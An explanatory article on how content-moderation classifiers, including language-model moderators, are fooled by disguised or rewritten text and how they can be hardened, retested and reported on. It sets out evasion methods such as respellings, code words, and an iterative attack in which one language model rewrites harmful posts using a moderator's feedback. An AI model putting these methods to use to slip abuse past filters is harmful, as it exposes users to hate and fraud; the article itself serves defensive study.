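A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group now use among themselves, often with pride or affection. All four classifiers got most reclaimed slurs wrong. Perspective recognised altered spellings best of the four, but it flagged nearly every sentence that rejected violence against a group and most of those that quoted hate to condemn it.

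Each row means little without its counterpart. SiftNinja looks excellent on negated hate only because it let almost everything through, including 91% of the hateful cases. The overall accuracy is also misleading. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have been more accurate than both BERT classifiers.

The first BERT classifier also protected women less than other groups. On cases that differed only in the group they named, it was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% of the time for each of the other six groups. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group.

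A filter can pass HateCheck and still fail in use. The test cases average nine words and stand alone, while abuse on a real site may depend on the conversation around it. The cases are also deliberately difficult, so a filter's scores do not show how often it errs on ordinary posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten more languages but left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

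### Disguises that people write themselves

Most character attacks follow rules that researchers invented. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues instead collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from over 18 million texts, many of them online comments. People repeat letters ("dirrrty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), or respell a word so that it sounds the same ("republikan").

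To find such spellings, their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code for its sound. It keeps the first letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, treating a look-alike such as "0" as the letter it resembles. For a word $w$, the program then retrieves

$$G(w) = \{\, w' : S(w') = S(w) \ \text{and} \ \text{lev}(w, w') \le d \,\}$$

where $S$ is the sound code, $\text{lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance and $d$ is the limit on it. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both have the code DI630 and are two edits apart, so they match if $d$ is 2. But "dirt" has the same code and is only one edit away, so the method also picks up some ordinary words.

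Le and colleagues then checked how many machine-made alterations of offensive words ever appear in real comments. For Reddit, they altered five common words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they altered more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% |
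| VIPER (adds accents to letters) | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO was bound to do well here because it had collected its spellings from similar comments. The low figures for the other attacks are more informative because they show that DeepWordBug, for example, tests filters on spellings that hardly anyone uses.

Misspellings that people have written are also harder to correct. Le and colleagues tested ANTHRO, which uses such misspellings, and TextBugger on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. After accented and look-alike letters were converted to ordinary ones, each attack succeeded about 81% of the time. A spelling corrector then cut TextBugger's rate to 66% but ANTHRO's only to 74%. People who compared the two attacks' texts judged that ANTHRO's kept the meaning better and looked more like human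 writing. TextBugger, for example, turned "dumb" into "dub" and "garbage" into "gabrage".

The altered spellings that people use do not necessarily fool a filter, so *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of them, treats them as separate from adversarial examples. In a test on 200 toxic comments, Perspective handled these human spellings fairly well but did very badly against an attack that searched for the most damaging mix of human spellings and TextBugger edits. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when human spellings replaced half of each sentence at random, and to 0.12 under the attack. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but since every comment was toxic, it must be the share that Perspective caught.

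Some users replace a word with a code word, such as "unalive" for "kill", instead of altering its spelling. This habit is often called algospeak. Blocking the code word may also block its innocent uses. Not everyone who evades a filter is abusive. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists in China replace censored words with others that sound the same.

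Which disguise is hardest to detect depends on the language and the classifier. For Korean, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that a BERT-type classifier trained on disguised text misclassified 27% of texts with sound-based respellings, 35% of those with altered spacing and syllable structure, and 36% of those with added symbols and emojis.

### Recent filters and language models

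Researchers can rarely test a platform's own filter without exposing users to abuse. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoided this by setting up private streams on Twitch, a live video site, and sending messages that only their own accounts could see. At its strictest setting, Twitch's AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. About 90% of those it missed contained no swear words. The researchers then replaced the neutral names of groups with slurs in 110 of the missed messages, and AutoMod blocked all 110.

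A filter that depends so heavily on particular words should be easy to evade by altering them. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o disguise 50 offensive phrases in six ways, including added spaces and changed spelling. AutoMod caught all the original phrases but only 4% of them under some disguises. It still recognised a few highly offensive words in every form except spelt backwards.

Platforms are now moving to large language models, which can follow a written policy and were trained on far more slang. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 5,002 real Chinese posts covering abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising. All had got past a platform's moderation before users reported them.

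The attack handles similar posts in groups of 5 to 25. An attacking language model rewrites each group under one set of instructions, and the moderator judges each rewrite and gives its reasons. The attacking model also checks whether the harmful intent is still recognisable, then uses this feedback to revise the instructions. It keeps a revision only if the group's overall score improves. The table shows the percentage of harmful posts that got through, first as users wrote them and then after 12 rounds of rewriting. Rewrites count only if they passed the intent check.

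| Moderator | All posts, as written | All posts, rewritten | Abuse only, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 |

Every post in the test had already got past one filter, so the first column does not show that these models miss a third of all harmful posts. The increase after rewriting is stronger evidence, since the moderators used the same instructions both times. Twelve rounds would also fit within a budget of 50 queries per text. But a real user would rarely get a written explanation of each refusal, so the attack is stronger than most that a platform will face.

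The success rate also depends heavily on the model that rewrites the posts. Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, partly because it rarely refused. Against Gemini, it got 73.0% of the posts through, compared with 39.9% for the smaller Qwen3-32B and 12.3% for GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or produced harmless text. Rewrites developed against one moderator still got past another 49% to 55% of the time, so an attacker could develop them on a different model from the one they were targeting.

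People checked a sample of the rewrites that got through. They found harmful intent in 84% of those the automatic check had accepted and in 77% of those it had rejected. If these rates apply to the seven models above, the true average is between 67% and 83%, compared with the reported 80.3%. The range is rough, partly because the paper's sample sizes do not quite add up.

A disguise can also make text unreadable to people. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), another test of language models on disguised Chinese, points out that such text reveals little about moderation, so its altered characters keep enough of their shape for readers to recover the phrase.

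### Harmless posts that filters remove

Jian and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly in their test. Other studies show that false alarms can be common. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless messages that used sensitive words in an educational or empowering context, which Twitch's rules allow. Twitch's AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. In the 2018 tests, Gröndahl and colleagues raised Perspective's score for "You are great" from 3% to 82% by adding a swear word before "great".

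Training data explains part of the problem. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender in Perspective's training data were toxic. The labels were mostly right, but the model learnt to treat the names of groups as signs of abuse. Commercial services still had this weakness in 2025. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of them for *Lost in Moderation*. All five removed too much counter-speech, in which people answer or condemn hate, and too many reclaimed slurs. They also let through too much hate speech in coded language.

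In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None agreed reliably with annotators from the communities the slurs target, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the annotators assumed that each post's writer belonged to the targeted community, which a filter usually cannot tell from a single post.

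Dialect poses a similar problem. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. Making a filter better at catching disguised spellings could worsen this, because dialect writing also departs from standard spelling. A defence that matches words by sound could confuse harmless words with offensive ones, just as ANTHRO's code does not distinguish "dirt" from "dirty".

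Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people, because most posts are harmless. Suppose a site receives a million posts a day, 1% of them abusive, and hardening raises the share of abuse its filter catches from 70% to 90%. The filter then removes 2,000 more abusive posts a day. If its false-alarm rate also rises from 1% to 2%, it removes 9,900 more harmless posts a day. Before and after hardening a filter, a developer should therefore run it on HateCheck's 11 harmless tests and on a sample of ordinary posts labelled by speakers of the relevant dialects.

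## Making a classifier harder to fool

A developer whose classifier has failed a robustness test can clean the text before classifying it, retrain the classifier, add a detector for altered posts, or switch to a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. Cleaning deals with look-alike letters and hidden characters, but replaced words and paraphrases require one of the other methods.

### Adversarial training

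Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The developer attacks the classifier on its own training texts, adds the altered texts that fooled it to the training data, and trains it again. The retrained classifier has new weak points, so the developer attacks it again and repeats the process. The aim is to find model parameters $\theta$ that keep the error $L$ low even on the worst permitted version of each text:

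$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$. The attack searches $S(x)$ for the maximum, which training then tries to minimize. The toolkit by Morris and colleagues includes a module for this procedure.

Searching for adversarial examples is slow. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, used PWWS to generate adversarial examples equal to only 10% of the training set. Training on them raised a small convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews under a PWWS attack from 4.4% to 5.3%. BERT gained more, from 40.7% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect the method needs far more examples than existing attacks can supply.

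A2T uses the classifier's gradient to generate adversarial examples quickly. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), by Yoo and Qi, reports that training with A2T made models more robust against several other attacks. Some of the models also became more accurate on ordinary text.

### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues save more time by not checking whether an altered text fools the classifier. Their method, SP-Defense, changes one word in a training text, keeps the original label and trains on the result. It chooses the new word in three ways:

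- **Random augmentation** puts a random word from the classifier's vocabulary in a random position.
- **Gradient-based augmentation** picks the replacement that should do the most damage. It uses the same kind of gradient estimate as EUBA but hides no words, so one gradient calculation covers every position in the text.
- **Special-word augmentation** inserts a word that is much more common in another class, at least 2.7 times as common if the paper's logarithm is the natural one. This covers words that an attacker might use but that are missing from the classifier's vocabulary.

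Half of the texts in each training batch get gradient-based changes. The other half is a random mixture of unaltered texts and texts with one of the other two kinds of change.

The table gives SP-Attack's success rate after each kind of training. The last column gives clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered text) before and after SP-Defense.

| Test set and classifier | No defence | Random only | A2T | SP-Defense | Clean accuracy |
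|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% | 93.7%, 94.3% |
| AG News, DistilBERT | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% | 94.0%, 94.3% |
| MR, BERT | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% | 87.7%, 87.5% |
| MR, DistilBERT | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 85.9%, 85.1% |
| SST-2, BERT | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 80.6%, 79.3% |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% | 78.7%, 78.2% |
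| Hate speech, BERT | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% | 94.5%, 93.7% |
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% | 93.3%, 92.0% |

The defence worked best for BERT on AG News, where it raised accuracy under attack from about 16% to 63%. The attack's success rate fell from 82.7% against the undefended classifier to 33.7% against the defended one. The MIT article by Chandler compares the 33.7% with 66%, but 66% is the attack's success rate against a rival defence, random augmentation.

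SP-Defense did not help DistilBERT on MR, and the two rival defences made it easier to fool. The undefended rate of 73.2% is unusually low; the other seven range from 82% to 94%. Further training seems to have removed whatever made that classifier resistant.

Clean accuracy changed little, falling by at most 1.3 percentage points. SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, attacks that can change several words, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

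The comparison with A2T is uneven. SP-Defense used 20,000 extra training batches of 32 texts, as many as the original training, while A2T used three extra passes through the data, which is fewer than 1,000 batches for a set of about 10,000 film reviews. Random augmentation used the same amount of extra training as SP-Defense, so comparing SP-Defense with it is fairer.

Much of the improvement in single-word robustness did not carry over to new texts. For BERT on MR, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts. The 99.8% is also a warning sign, because SP-Defense keeps the old label even if the new word reverses the meaning, and so may train a classifier to ignore a change from "good" to "awful". Clean accuracy would not reveal this, because it is measured on unedited reviews.

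### Moving word vectors instead of replacing words

Another kind of adversarial training alters the numbers that represent the words. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real word, so no search through synonyms is necessary. If $\delta$ is the change to the vectors and $g$ the gradient of the error, each step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert}$$

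where $\alpha$ is the step size. After several steps, the classifier trains on the altered vectors with the correct label. Most versions, including one called FreeLB, keep $\delta$ below a small limit.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared ten existing defences under the same attacks, which earlier studies had not done. The attacks had to keep sentence similarity above 0.84 and could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review. The researchers also removed FreeLB's limit and let it take more steps, calling the result FreeLB++. These are BERT's accuracies:

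| Training | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-ATTACK | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| With adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

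Training BERT on moved vectors made it slightly more accurate on ordinary text, so making a classifier more robust does not always make it less accurate. FreeLB++, the researchers' own method, was not the best defense against BERT-ATTACK on news. Even with FreeLB++, TextFooler brought accuracy down to about half.

### Training against one attack may not stop another

The strongest evidence on this comes from models that rank texts. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. An attack that edits text succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. An attack that inserts a sentence into a relevant passage succeeds if the sentence raises the passage's score but contributes nothing to it.

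In the table, the first three attack columns give the average number of steps an attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512 steps, so higher numbers are better for the defender. The last column gives the attack's success rate.

| Reranker trained against | Typos and moved words | HotFlip swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
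| Typos and moved words | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Moved word vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker against either typos or word swaps helped it resist both, but didn't help against inserted sentences. Training against inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Combining all four kinds of training gave the broadest protection and slightly improved ordinary search results.

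Each attack tested up to 256 versions per step for 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 versions. These attacks still fooled the combined reranker 81% to 95% of the time. Tamber and colleagues found that testing fewer versions made the models look more robust than they were.

The pattern seen in the reranker fits the evidence on classifiers, though a reranker does a different job from a moderation filter. The RoBERTa classifier in the InCrediblAE competition had been trained on BERT-ATTACK's examples, but several teams still changed its answer on every fact-checking text. It makes sense to train a filter for user posts on texts with added friendly words and harmless sentences, as well as texts with typos and synonyms.

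### Detecting altered text

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and looks for signs that someone has altered the text. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words. In ELECTRA's training, a second model replaces about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to tell which ones are new. Word-replacing attacks leave similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses the model without further training. It works in four steps:

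1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. The program hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It submits both versions to the classifier and records the probability of the label that the classifier gave the submitted text.
4. It squares the difference between the two probabilities and flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a difference of 0.3.

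In one example, a classifier gave a news item about an email scam a 97% probability of being science and technology news. TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became world news, at 54%. With the suspicious tokens hidden, the classifier returned to science and technology at 96%. That leaves at most 4% for world news, so the squared difference is at least

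$$(0.54 - 0.04)^2 = 0.25$$

and RTD-Guard flags the text. Hiding a few words in an ordinary text usually changes the probability much less.

The next table gives the share of adversarial examples detected on AG News when each detector also flags 10% of unaltered texts. The perplexity detector flags wording to which a language model assigns low probability. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes. "Strict TextFooler" is the version with tighter rules on similarity and grammar.

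| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

RTD-Guard did about as well on IMDB and Yelp reviews. The result for strict TextFooler matters most because it suggests that the detector does not depend on clumsy replacements like "leiter". Processing 2,444 texts took 35.3 seconds with RTD-Guard, about four times as long as the 8.9 seconds with the classifier alone.

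A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for most platforms. If one post in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 98% of those posts and flags 10% of the rest would flag about 102 honest posts for every adversarial one. A platform would need a stricter threshold, so the detection rate at that threshold matters more than the one in the table.

Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against an attacker who knows about it. The attacks they used queried only the classifier. An informed attacker could run the same public ELECTRA model on each candidate and keep only those that change the label without triggering the detector. This would take roughly two queries per candidate instead of one, because the attacker would also have to query the version with hidden words. The tests also covered only replaced words, so the results do not apply to typos or fluent paraphrases.

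Detectors can be much less effective against an informed attacker. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports a test in which attackers could query both the detector and the classifier. FGWS did poorly, probably because the attackers could avoid rare words. The paper's own detector, which substitutes words at random and takes a vote, remained effective. The paper suggests that the randomness makes it harder for an attacker to tell which edits are helping.

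Attackers can also target the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) considers a website where a detector checks posts that the classifier has passed, and a human moderator reviews any the detector flags. The attack alters a post so that the detector flags it even though the classifier labels it correctly. Moderators who see many of these false alarms may stop trusting the detector.

### Guarantees for a list of synonyms

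Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated set, usually synonym replacements, can alter the classifier's output on a given text. Trying every combination is impossible, because a 43-word news item with eight synonyms per word has $9^{43}$, or about $10^{41}$, versions.

Interval bounds avoid trying them one by one. Take a toy classifier that adds up a number for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose that "good" counts 1.2 and its synonyms "fine" and "decent" count 0.8 and 0.5, while "plot" counts 0.1 and "story" counts −0.1. The lowest possible total for "good plot" is

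$$0.5 + (-0.1) = 0.4$$

This is above zero, so all six versions are certainly positive. In a neural network, the program carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer in the same way.

The bounds become looser with every layer because the method treats values that depend on each other as if they could vary independently. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. Training a classifier to pass checks based on these loose bounds can make it less accurate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, interval training lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 88.7% to 78.6% but raised its accuracy under attack to about 72%. They did not try it on BERT, where earlier research had found it impractical.

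Random smoothing works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of a text with random changes, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. SAFER swaps in random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words. Suppose that each copy of a 20-word sentence shows only two words, and an attacker has changed two of the 20. The chance that a copy shows neither changed word is

$$\frac{18}{20} \times \frac{17}{19} \approx 0.805$$

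The attacker can therefore affect at most 19.5% of the copies. If more than 69.5% of the copies voted for the original label, that label keeps its majority after any two-word change. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, RanMASK classified 100 copies of each news item and lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%.

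Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how steeply a network's output can change and how quickly that steepness can itself change. If $\delta$ is the change to the input numbers, the bound on output $F_i$ is

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Here $M$ holds the largest possible slopes and $T$ the largest possible curvatures. Training adds both to the error it minimizes. A text is safe if the correct class leads by more than the scores can change. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound without the second. The curvature term can only loosen the bound, so any benefit must come from training the network to be smoother.

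The paper's headline figure is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. This is not a count of texts with a proof. It is the network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, measured only on texts it had classified correctly. Clean accuracy fell from 72.6% to 63.3%, so the share of all texts classified correctly under attack is about

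$$0.633 \times 0.907 \approx 57\%$$

The paper gives 67.3% for the best rival, a method that limits only the slope. That figure is below the rival's clean accuracy of 72.8%, which might suggest that it covers all texts. If it does, the rival did better.

S-GBT covers only two older network designs, a convolutional network and an LSTM, and Bouri and colleagues leave deleted words to future work. No guarantee based on a synonym list covers typos, paraphrases, added sentences or words missing from the list. If the list wrongly pairs "cheap" with "expensive", the guarantee also covers a swap that should change the label. The guarantee is only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

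### How a repair can look better than it is

Some defences do well because the defender knows which words the attacker will use. Wang and colleagues' synonym encoding replaces every word in a group of synonyms with the group's most common member before classification. With this encoding, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 89.3% under attack and 89.5% on clean text. But the attacks and the defence took their synonyms from the same word vectors, so the encoding undid many of the replacements. In tests by Li and colleagues, the SAFER defence kept 46.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack on AG News when it used the attacker's synonym list, but only 31.8% when it used a different one.

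Other defences leave the classifier easy to fool but hide the information an attack uses to find helpful edits. This problem is known as masked gradients. SAFER, for example, can combine the results from its copies of a text by averaging their raw scores or by counting votes. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Small edits rarely change the vote, which leaves little to guide an attack that depends on gradual changes in the score. An attack designed to use only the predicted label might still succeed.

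Overconfidence has the same effect, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Suppose the raw score for propaganda leads by 3, and replacing a word cuts the lead to 2. The probability falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so the attack keeps the edit. If the classifier multiplies its raw scores by 10, the leads become 30 and 20, and both probabilities round to 1.0000. The scaling changes no labels, but it hides the edit's effect from the attack. According to the paper, adversarial training can produce this effect by accident, so part of its apparent benefit may not be real. A tester with access to the raw scores can divide them by a constant before the softmax step and run the attack again.

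Testing a retrained classifier on old adversarial examples is also misleading. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on adversarial examples that PWWS had generated from AG News. The retrained LSTM correctly classified 86% of the texts that PWWS had altered to fool the undefended LSTM, but its accuracy was 56% when PWWS searched for new examples against it.

### A retest procedure

1. **Set aside new texts.** The developer needs one set for training, one for choosing settings, and a final set that plays no part in the repair. Without the final set, a developer could mistake the 99.8% that SP-Defense reached on training reviews for the 83.1% it reached on new ones.

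2. **Measure what the repair cost.** Compare clean accuracy before and after, separately for each class and language, along with the false-alarm rate. An unchanged average can hide a filter that now misses more abuse and blocks fewer harmless posts.

3. **Try edits that should change the answer.** Negate an insult, reverse the opinion in a review, or change the date in a true claim. A classifier that keeps its old label on these has learnt to ignore meaning.

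4. **Attack the repaired system from the beginning.** Include cleaning steps and any detector in every query, and let the attack see the detector's answer. Count a success only if the text fools the classifier and passes the detector.

5. **Add attacks that the training did not use.** If the training used replaced words, test misspellings, paraphrases and added sentences too. Keep the similarity rules and the query budget the same before and after the repair.

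6. **Look for hidden scores.** Rescale overconfident outputs, average raw scores instead of counting votes, and run an attack that uses only labels. Examples made on the undefended classifier are useful here as an extra check. If they succeed more often than a direct attack that uses scores, the defence is probably hiding information. A much larger query budget can show whether the repair has removed weaknesses or only made them slower to find.

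7. **Have people relabel a sample from both runs.** A repair may block mostly invalid examples and leave the valid ones, or do the reverse, so the raw success rates are not enough.

8. **Compare the same texts before and after.** The two classifiers get different texts right, which changes the denominator of the success rate. Accuracy under attack avoids this. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the repaired classifier gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the old one does. The difference is unlikely to be chance if

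$$|b - c| > 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

With $b = 60$ and $c = 30$, the difference of 30 is above the limit of about 18.6, so the improvement is probably real. With $b = 25$ and $c = 15$, the difference of 10 is below the limit of 12.4, so the developer needs more texts to tell whether the improvement is real.

If the repair fails, the developer can add the new adversarial examples to the next round of training. If any of them came from the final set, the developer has to either leave those out or use a new final set for the next test.

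## Using classifiers on news sites and social media

No fix makes a classifier impossible to fool, so a site has to decide how much to let it do on its own. On the largest platforms, classifiers already make most removal decisions without human involvement.

### How platforms use them

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU for breaking its rules. Automated systems made 94.1% of those removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026). Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 87% of them automatically, and restored 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

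Meta is moving content review from human reviewers to language models. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company said AI did half of its content review. Meta hopes to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*.

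In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the new systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts they should have left up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both accounts. Both can be true, because an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. Meta's figures also don't show how well the systems handle posts that people have reworded to evade them.

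A platform can remove a post that a classifier flags, show it to fewer people, label it, restrict it to adults or stop paying its author. Showing the post to fewer people does less harm than removing it if the classifier is wrong. It also gives an attacker less information, because a drop in readers is harder to interpret than a removal.

A news site's comment section gets far fewer posts than a social media platform, so the site has more choice in how to moderate them. If it receives 2,000 comments a day and its filter holds back 5%, a moderator can read those 100 in less than two hours at a minute each, and the site hardly needs automatic removal.

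### What EU law makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform, so many small news sites do not have to report. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and give the figures separately for each official EU language.

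The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out which figures platforms must give for each moderation system:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right.
- **Precision** is the share of removed posts that did break the rules.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed.

The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared those of eight large platforms. These are some of the figures that the companies gave:

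| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 |
| Instagram | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

High accuracy means little when few posts break the rules. If 0.5% of posts do, a filter with Facebook's precision and recall would be about 99.7% accurate but would miss 48% of the prohibited posts. YouTube's figures are an extreme case. If all three come from the same sample, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and a filter that removed nothing would have been just as accurate.

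Evasion should lower recall, but what recall measures depends on how a platform counts the posts it missed. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's 93.8% recall is also the share of violating content that its systems acted on without human review, so TikTok seems to count only the violations it eventually found. If a reworded post fools the filter and nobody reports it, the calculation leaves it out. Successful evasion could therefore leave the published recall almost unchanged.

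Platforms have to publish a measure of how much prohibited content people see, such as its share of all views, but they do not have to report any test on reworded text. If a platform estimates this measure by having people check a random sample of viewed posts, the estimate will include posts that got past the filter, so it is more useful than recall for judging evasion.

Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages and X for only seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A national average could easily hide a weakness in one language, like those in the Arabic classifiers.

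The platforms also give conflicting accounts of how much of their moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their individual decisions in the EU's database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as manual, although it had made them almost instantly.

### From a success rate to a catch rate

Suppose that people submit 10,000 prohibited posts a day to a platform and its filter catches 9,000. Users reword and resubmit a fifth of the caught posts, which makes 1,800 new attempts. If the attack success rate is 30%, another 540 posts get through. The filter now stops 8,460 of the original 10,000, so its catch rate falls from 90% to 84.6%. The number of prohibited posts that readers can see rises by more than half, from 1,000 to 1,540.

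If $c$ is the original catch rate, $r$ the share of caught posts that authors reword and $s$ the share of rewordings that pass, the new catch rate is

$$c' = c\,(1 - r s)$$

| Caught posts reworded | Rewordings that pass | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 76.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 89.2% |

A laboratory test can estimate only $s$. The last row shows that even a very successful attack does little damage if hardly anyone uses it. A platform can estimate $r$ from its own records by counting how often a near-copy follows a rejected post.

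Two corrections pull in opposite directions. Some rewordings no longer break the rules, so $s$ should count only those that people would still want removed. But authors can also try more than once. If each of three attempts has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 65.7\%$$

and the catch rate falls to 78.2%. Real attempts are not independent, because a post that is hard to disguise once will probably be hard to disguise again, so the true figure should lie between 78.2% and 84.6%.

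### Making the filter harder to probe

Hiding the classifier's scores does little harm to honest users, since few need to know their post's exact score. It hampers attacks like TextFooler, which use the scores, but not attacks like CAMOUFLAGE, which use only the classifier's decision.

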